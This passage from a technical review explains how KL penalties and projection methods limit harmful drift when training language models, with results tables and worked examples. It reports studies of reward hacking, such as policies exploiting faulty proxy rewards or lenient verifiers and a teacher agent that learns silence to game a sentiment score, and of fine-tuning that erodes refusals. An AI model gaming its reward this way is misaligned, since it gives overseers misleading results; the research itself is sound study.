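|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
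| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. Comparing states as well as actions helped most on the glucose task, where it closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. On the pandemic task, the improvement was small compared with the remaining gap. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty.

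Each figure comes from the penalty weight that gave the best result on the true reward, so a developer who lacks the true reward can't choose the weight that way. In theory, the weight should be proportional to √(1 − r²), but estimating r also requires some measurements of the true reward. State-visit divergences are hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used it to estimate them. The penalty's accuracy therefore depends on the accuracy of that network.

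### When no penalty weight works

A suitable weight may not exist. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether one does in four gridworlds (simple simulated tasks on a grid). For each gridworld, they trained a safe but limited policy, a good policy that had access to the true reward, and a policy that exploited the faulty reward. They then checked whether any weight on the state-visit distance from the safe policy would rank the good policy first.

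Sometimes no KL penalty weight makes the good policy score highest. Suppose the safe, good and exploiting policies earn measured rewards of 10, 12 and 30, and the last two are at distances of 2 and 3 from the safe policy. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below (12 − 10)/2 = 1, and it beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above (30 − 12)/(3 − 2) = 18, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

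In the gridworlds, whether a suitable penalty weight existed depended on the task and on how the researchers added randomness to the policies. When they chose actions by a softmax of estimated values, which favours better actions but doesn't always take the best, a suitable weight existed in all ten seeds of one task and in none for the other three. When the policies instead took a random action 5% of the time, the square root of chi-squared worked in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds on the four tasks, and KL in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0%. The task where neither penalty worked has a switch that raises the measured reward for each rock from −1 to 10, while a diamond, the intended target, earns 1.

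This test compares three finished policies without training any with the penalty. Such training might find a fourth policy that is better than the safe one and avoids the exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues did get improvements in their own gridworld. But the test shows that the penalty can fail when good behaviour is far from the safe policy and an exploit is nearby or very rewarding.

### Rewards unrelated to harm

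The most favourable case for KL-penalised training is a reward that has nothing to do with safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* analyses training on maths and code, where a program called a verifier checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The analysis groups answers by the type of reasoning they follow and assumes that each type has a fixed success rate g and a fixed safety rate s. The best policy multiplies the probability of each type by w = exp(g/β), up to a constant. The resulting change in the overall safety rate is:

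safety drift = covariance of s and w / average of w

Both the covariance and the average are taken under the reference model. The paper states this as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but the algebra gives its exact value. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change, however small β is.

If they aren't independent, the paper bounds the drift by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound is often too loose to help. When β is very small, the best policy over individual answers keeps only those that pass the check. If half of the reference policy's answers pass, the chi-squared divergence is then 1, and the bound allows safety to fall from 100% to zero.

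A 0-or-1 reward does give a different kind of useful limit. If the reference's answers pass the check with probability q, the best policy can't multiply any answer's probability by more than 1/q. Suppose 1% of answers use an unsafe shortcut that always passes, and 20% of the others pass. Then q is about 0.21, and the unsafe share can rise to at most about 5%. But on a problem that the reference solves once in 10,000 attempts, the limit is a factor of 10,000.

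Developers can't confirm independence by looking only at the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a related problem, a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Suppose the reference policy gives 30% correct answers, 10% wrong answers that pass and 60% that fail. With a very small β, the best policy gives 75% correct answers and 25% wrong ones that pass. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the penalty keeps them in the reference policy's 3:1 ratio.

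Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a loss of correct answers, because the record would look the same if the correct and incorrect labels were swapped. The result covers a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verifier's reward. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, until they added correctness labels from audits of some answers. Detecting a link between reward and harm likewise requires safety labels.

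*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* measured safety before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, training with verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, raised it by about 25 points. The results for individual models are more mixed. This table gives the harmful-answer rate on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

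| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
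| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Both large improvements came from the least safe starting model. The other four models trained with verifiable rewards became more harmful on this set, though three of the increases were small. The safest starting model had the largest increase, from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond sampling error. It was still much safer than the two supervised models built from the same starting point.

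The KL penalty probably doesn't explain these results. In the paper's training runs, β was 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At 0.001, a policy 50 nats from the reference would lose only 0.05 in reward, while a correct answer earns 1. The penalty also applied only to the maths prompts used in training, so it didn't directly restrict answers to harmful requests. A weak link between the maths reward and harm, and early stopping, which the researchers also used, are more plausible explanations.

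## Why the same KL distance can be harmless or harmful

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of whether the change is harmful. In the earlier refusal example, lowering the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.8 gave a KL divergence of 0.044. Raising it from 0.9 to about 0.976 gives the same divergence. The first change doubles the rate of harmful answers and the second cuts it by about three-quarters, but the KL penalty is the same for both. The reward determines which change training produces. How well the penalty limits a harmful change depends on the reference model and on the prompts used to compute the average divergence.

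### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point to increase a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

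With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. After the gold score peaks, it falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence in the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times in the reinforcement learning formula.

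The KL value at which the decline starts varies. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, and reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of only about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods. They also note that some changes raise KL without affecting either score, while very small, well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

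Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models judged the answers during training. Judges that didn't reason before scoring eventually gave most policies the top score of 9, but a stronger judge found severe reward hacking in all of them, which a KL penalty didn't prevent.

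### Correcting unreliable updates

The sign of an answer's advantage determines whether an update makes that answer more or less likely. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a bad answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method designed to reduce the influence of answers whose advantage signs are easy to flip.

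For each answer, SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign:

radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here A is the answer's advantage, h is the list of features that the last layer receives for this answer, and h̄ is the average list for the group of answers to the same prompt. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius and sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch has a radius below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the advantage is 0.2. If the answer's features are 1 away from the average, the radius is 0.2 and the update has half its normal strength. At a distance of 4, the radius is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, which reverses the update.

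The researchers compared this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, on summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). A stronger model labelled the pairs of answers from which the reward model learned. It also judged the final policies, but it took no part in optimising them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won against reference answers:

| Task and model | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
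|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made both models worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO lost to Dr. GRPO in only one setting, by a small margin, though another method, BSPO, reached 78.3% there.

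The two methods also differed at equal KL divergence on TL;DR. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers fell towards 50% (chance level) under Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. True reward under Dr. GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, but even stopping there would have left it below SignCert-PO's final result.

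KL distance still mattered. Ono and colleagues trained the Pythia 1B model with SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO, using KL weights of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.001, the weakest penalty on distance, true reward collapsed under both methods. At the two higher weights, SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO.

The settings for every method came from a search that used the true score, as did the best penalty weights in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues. A large radius also shows only that the sign is stable, so a reward model with a stable preference for harmful answers would pass the test.

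Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise changed the reward signal, without an explicit KL penalty. Their method adds a bonus that accounts for possible errors in the learned reward. The true reward with this method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

### Dropping old behaviour costs little

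The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which has the new policy as its first argument. It penalises a policy heavily for giving answers that the reference would almost never give, but much less for losing answers that the reference often gives. If a policy stops using a behaviour that had probability q and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else the same, the reverse KL divergence is −ln(1 − q). Dropping one of two equally common ways to solve a problem therefore gives a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. The forward KL divergence, with the reference first, grows without limit as the new policy's probability of the dropped behaviour approaches zero. In an example from *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a policy that abandons one of two modes has a reverse KL of 0.689 and a forward KL of 8.31.

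Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied this weakness in long training runs on maths. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its score on AIME 2024 began to fall. They then used this best checkpoint as the reference and continued training with different KL weights. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. The reward came from checking whether answers were correct, so errors in a learned reward model didn't cause the decline.

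Raising the weight reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. This fits the researchers' explanation that the policy was concentrating on a few shortcuts and losing solution methods that generalise better.

Their remedy, ARMOR, adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of training answers, drops the penalty, and optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference. On AIME 2024, this raised the 7B model's score from 37.1% to 43.0% and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.0% to 48.1%. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which biases those results upward, but scores on AIME 2025 also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1% for the 7B model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. When they used the mixture without the added answers, performance eventually collapsed.

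The same arithmetic applies to refusals, which Huang and colleagues didn't measure. If the reference refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a policy that never refuses can have a reverse KL of only 4.6 nats on that request. At a weight of 0.001, the KL penalty reduces the reward by only 0.0046. Adding correct maths answers to the training data wouldn't directly preserve refusals either.

### When the reference only imitates trusted people

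A reference model trained to predict human text only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such a model and still act in ways those people never would.

One reason is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies that are both close to a third can be far from each other. Suppose heads on a coin represents a harmful act, and the trusted policy never produces heads. An imitator with limited data can't rule heads out, so it gives heads a probability of 0.005. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, and the trusted policy's divergence from the imitator is about 0.005. But the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the new policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted policy never does.

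Harm remains rare in this example, but the paper's main theorem concerns an agent that makes harmful behaviour common. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program.

Suppose a simple event occurs that is absent from all the training data. One hypothesis is that people will go on acting as they always have. Another is that they act normally until this event and then do whatever maximises a certain reward. Both make the same predictions about all past data, so that data gives no reason to prefer either. The second hypothesis needs a longer program, but only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to reward-maximising behaviour, even if no trusted person would ever behave that way.

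A reward-seeking agent can turn this small probability into a near-certainty. For any target value v below the highest achievable reward, the theorem guarantees a policy that exceeds v after the new event and satisfies:

KL(policy ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward function, E is the new event, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The small constant d covers the code needed to search for a good policy. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

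This KL divergence doesn't grow with the number of future actions. If the total is 100 bits, the divergence is at most 69 nats, or 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 actions. A limit on average KL per action could therefore permit the policy if the agent runs for long enough.

More training data helps only a little. It makes the remaining new events more complicated, because simpler ones have already occurred. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

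### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward depended on how positive a separate model judged each student reply to be. Mixtral also served as the reference, and each 256-token conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. They built this limit into the agent's network because a constant penalty per token either had no effect on the agent or kept it from learning.

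With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher's first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher could produce this pattern only some of the time.

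With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model, Mixtral, does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore students even at that rate, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5 chose Mixtral's conversations over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

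Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower KL per token, but this didn't make the teacher behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look at total KL instead of KL per token.

The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are generally simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer can run exactly, and the danger it describes depends on an agent capable enough to find the harmful policy. Earning near-maximal reward must also require harmful behaviour, such as the agent taking control of its own reward. If any of these assumptions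 fails, an imitative reference may still give useful protection. A sufficiently tight limit on total KL could also prevent the failure, but it would restrict useful learning.

### A reference that asks for help

An action with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that makes better use of this.

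Their imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.7, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with probability 0.2.

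If the set of hypotheses includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would. A policy's KL divergence from the trusted people is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second, which can be measured, also limits the first. The correct hypothesis is very likely to stay in the set if the set is large enough. The imitator also asks for help less and less often, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time.

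No practical version exists. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained together might approximate the set. They hesitate to rely on this where catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. An agent that depends on human help also has to wait when nobody is available.

### Prompts outside the training average

Even with a perfect reference, a KL penalty constrains a policy only in the situations where training computes it. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) uses the KL divergence on a set of prompts to bound the change in a model's average score on those prompts, but it gives no bound for other prompts. In principle, a policy could match the reference on every training prompt and behave differently on all the rest. Because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, changes on some prompts tend to spread to others, but researchers have to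 measure how.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL divergence on a new task reliably predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities. Later measurements were less consistent. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL and losses on other tasks was 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL accompanied more forgetting on one dataset, but often less forgetting of instruction-following on another. That comparison had only six points for each model and task. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of just −0.19 between KL per token and the change in accuracy on earlier tasks, and −0.48 for KL per answer.

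An average can also hide severe changes among the prompts it does cover. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares methods for removing dangerous biological and cyber knowledge from a model, and measures their side effects on ordinary instructions. K-FADE's average KL divergence was 40% lower than that of the next best method, RMU. But both methods changed a small share of answers radically, and to a similar degree. K-FADE's average was lower because it changed the other answers less.

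*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides the closest measurement for safety. Models received safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The paper reports their scores on safety prompts as KL divergence grew. At the same divergence, models lost different amounts of safety depending on a setting in the earlier safety training, even though the paper's robust method and ordinary GRPO had given similar safety results before fine-tuning. A KL limit that is adequate for one safety-trained model may therefore be too loose for another.

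Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. A KL penalty computed only on the fine-tuning data was quite effective at preventing harmful behaviour from spreading beyond that task. But it also kept models from learning a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

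Developers can instead compute the penalty on the behaviour they want to preserve. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways to prevent harmful generalisation and found that a simple KL penalty on alignment data outperformed more sophisticated methods. Simply mixing such data into the training set wasn't enough. This approach leaves the main task freer to change, but it requires prompts that represent the relevant dangers.

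### Training without a KL penalty

Several recent methods for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues cite DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, as an example, and report that DeepSeek-R1 kept the penalty at a weight of only 0.001. According to *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), these methods dropped the penalty because a strict one keeps the model too close to its starting point to develop long chains of reasoning. *Kevin* (2025), on training a model to write code for graphics processors, reports that reward stopped rising even with a weight of 0.001. Its developers stabilised training by limiting gradient size instead.

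Removing the KL penalty can make a model worse outside the training task. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths with GRPO. Without the penalty, the model scored 61% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 51% with it. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, was 35%, compared with 48% with the penalty. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was also larger, at 0.21 compared with 0.125.

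CARE-RFT replaces the usual reverse KL penalty with one that limits how strongly training resists raising a token's probability. The paper reports that this achieves the maths gains of unrestricted training without the loss of reliability. But the limit also removes much of the protection against rare harmful tokens becoming more likely. If a token becomes 10,000 times as likely, the coefficient on its gradient is about 10.2 with ordinary reverse KL, but at most 0.22 with CARE-RFT when its parameter is 0.8.

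These tests cover facts and confidence, not refusals. The results in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* suggest that training a model with almost no penalty doesn't necessarily make it unsafe.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured harmful answers in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from many stages of training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rates for models that had reinforcement learning directly after pretraining varied widely with the objective:

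| Training objective | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixed | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Maths | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the maths model was slightly less safe than the base model (39.2% against 35.4%). The checkpoints differ in training data as well as objectives, so the figures don't show how much harm a KL penalty would have prevented or caused.

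## Fine-tuning that avoids safety-critical directions

A KL penalty limits how far a model's behaviour moves, whether or not the change affects safety. Other methods identify the weight changes that would most weaken refusals and other safety behaviour, and prevent fine-tuning from making them.

### Finding and protecting the directions

Let s be the gradient of a safety score, such as the average safety of a model's answers to harmful prompts. If fine-tuning proposes a weight change Δ, the tangent approximation predicts that the score will change by s·Δ. With u as s scaled to length 1, projection removes the part of Δ that lies along s:

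protected update = Δ − (u·Δ)u

If u is (0, 1) and the original fine-tuning update is (0.3, 0.4), the protected update is (0.3, 0), and its predicted effect on safety is zero. To protect several mutually perpendicular directions, the method subtracts the update's component along each one.

If the starting model is already as safe as it can be, the safety score is at a peak and its gradient is zero, so the linear approximation predicts no harm from any update. The effect of a small update then depends on the curvature in its direction. The Fisher information matrix F, which CPO uses for its KL limit, measures this curvature when calculated on safety prompts. A small update Δ gives a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀFΔ. A step of 0.1 in a direction where F has an eigenvalue of 100 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats, compared with 0.00005 nats where the eigenvalue is 0.01. The directions with the largest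 eigenvalues therefore need the most protection.

Many of these methods work with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) introduces GuardSpace, which uses a few hundred harmful prompts to find weight changes that don't disturb the network's internal response to such prompts. A projection then limits fine-tuning to those changes. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the harmfulness score was 52.0 without the projection and 3.6 with it. Maths accuracy was almost the same, at 28.6% and 28.0%.

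SafeLoRA needs no safety data, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). It compares a model's weights before and after alignment training to find the directions in which that training moved them. If a finished LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto those directions, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection. GuardSpace, by contrast, keeps updates away from sensitive directions.

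Both approaches assume that safety has directions of its own. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes this.

### How curvature bends the path

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task might seem safe even without projection, because a random direction in the space of n weights has, on average, only d/n of its squared length in any fixed d-dimensional subspace. With 100 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that fraction is one in 30 million.

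In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues reject this argument. Fine-tuning gradients aren't random, and a gradient that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can turn towards them as the weights change. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** safety depends mostly on a few directions, in which F has large eigenvalues.
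- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the model follows that gradient, the path bends into the sensitive directions at more than a minimum rate.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how these combine. Both weights start at zero. The task loss is −x − cxy and the safety loss is ½λy², so only y affects safety. The gradient of the task loss is (−1 − cy, −cx), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so fine-tuning at first increases x without changing y. Once x is positive, raising y also reduces the task loss, so y begins to grow at a rate of cx.

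Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Early in training, x is about t, y is about ct²/2, and the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8. With c = 0.1 and λ = 100, the safety loss is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Extending the first gradient in a straight line keeps y at zero, so it predicts no safety loss at either time.

The general argument has the same form. If g is the first gradient of the task loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the weights move by:

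−tg + (t²/2)Hg + smaller terms

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the second term dominates there, and the drift into those directions grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues suggest that this quartic growth explains why some safety failures seem sudden.

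### When the sensitive directions rotate

The quartic law describes fine-tuning without projection. In the two-weight model, removing the y component from every update keeps y at zero, so safety loss never appears. The objection to projection is that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, so directions found at the start go out of date.

If the safety loss is instead ½λ(y − 0.05x²)², the safest weights lie along the curve y = 0.05x² rather than the line y = 0, but y is still the only sensitive direction at the start. The table gives the safety loss when x reaches 2, with c and λ as before.

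| Training | Safest weights on a line | Safest weights on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.0 | Under 0.001 |
| Projection, direction found once | 0 | 2.0 |
| Projection, direction recomputed each time x grows by 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

Projection with the original direction keeps y at 0, while the safest value of y rises along the curve to 0.2. Recomputing the direction reduces this gap to 0.05 and the loss by a factor of 16. Ordinary fine-tuning happens to follow the curve almost exactly, so in this case projection makes the model less safe than ordinary fine-tuning does.

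That case satisfies all three parts of the instability condition, yet its safety loss stays close to zero, so the condition alone doesn't guarantee quartic growth. The published proof has a corresponding gap because it subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. An appendix on rotating directions also requires the coupling to be stronger than the rotation, but it keeps the same error term.

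The theory also assumes that the starting model is optimal, meaning its answers match the developer's safety standard exactly. Real models fall short, so their safety gradient isn't zero. Fine-tuning can then raise or lower safety in proportion to t, which would outweigh a t⁴ term early in training. The paper offers a weaker assumption, but it still excludes starting models whose safety a small update could improve to first order.

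### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is low-rank and whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicts harm. They didn't track how safety loss grew over time or measure the curvature coupling, which they considered too computationally demanding. The quartic law has therefore been derived but not directly tested.

For the first test, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used random projection to compress the gradient of each weight matrix. They then built an approximate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, and a few eigenvalues dominated in every Fisher matrix. Some of this concentration comes from the sample size, since 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

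*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured safety and general knowledge with the same number of examples, which makes the results easier to compare. The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science questions.

For the second test, Springer and colleagues defined an overlap score. It takes the weight change Δ from a finished fine-tuning run, compresses it in the same way, and calculates ΔᵀFΔ. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. Another language model then rated the answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5:

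| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
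| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When fine-tuning updated all the weights, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the benign datasets. It was not clearly higher for the selected Alpaca examples, even though they made both models much more harmful. Earlier researchers had picked these examples by matching gradients to find benign data that breaks safety. The paper groups GSM8K with the benign, low-overlap datasets, yet fine-tuning Qwen on it raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

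With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable. LoRA fine-tuning on two of the benign datasets slightly reduced LLaMA's harmfulness, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is a little too strong.

The overlap score is computed from the finished weight change, so it can give a warning before safety testing but not before training. It also doesn't show how the overlap arose. Training on bad medical advice may move the weights in safety-critical directions from the first step, in which case the loss would grow with t² and curvature coupling wouldn't be needed to explain the overlap.

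Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence that the sensitive geometry changes. After they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue for safety in one of the last layer's weight matrices rose to 11.2 times its earlier value, while the corresponding eigenvalue for science questions rose to only 1.2 times. A Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning would not reflect this increase.

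They also tested whether data with little initial conflict is safe, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused every harmful request in their benchmark. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model complied with 83% of those requests. It still complied with 54% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. However, these updates were large, so the result is weak evidence about small steps. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 52%.

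LoRA delayed the damage in the same model, which complied with 24.5% of harmful requests after 100 Alpaca examples and 58.8% after 5,000. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, 10 safety examples were enough to restore full refusal.

### Recomputing the protected directions

If the directions go out of date, one remedy is to find them again during training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested this in the reverse situation, where safety training can harm a model's general abilities. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), calculates gradients on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples and removes the components along those gradients from each safety update. It recalculates the gradients every few steps.

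The table shows how the refresh interval affected Qwen2.5-7B when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. SimpleQA tests factual recall, and a higher StrongREJECT score in this table means a safer model.

| Protected directions | SimpleQA | MMLU | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 |
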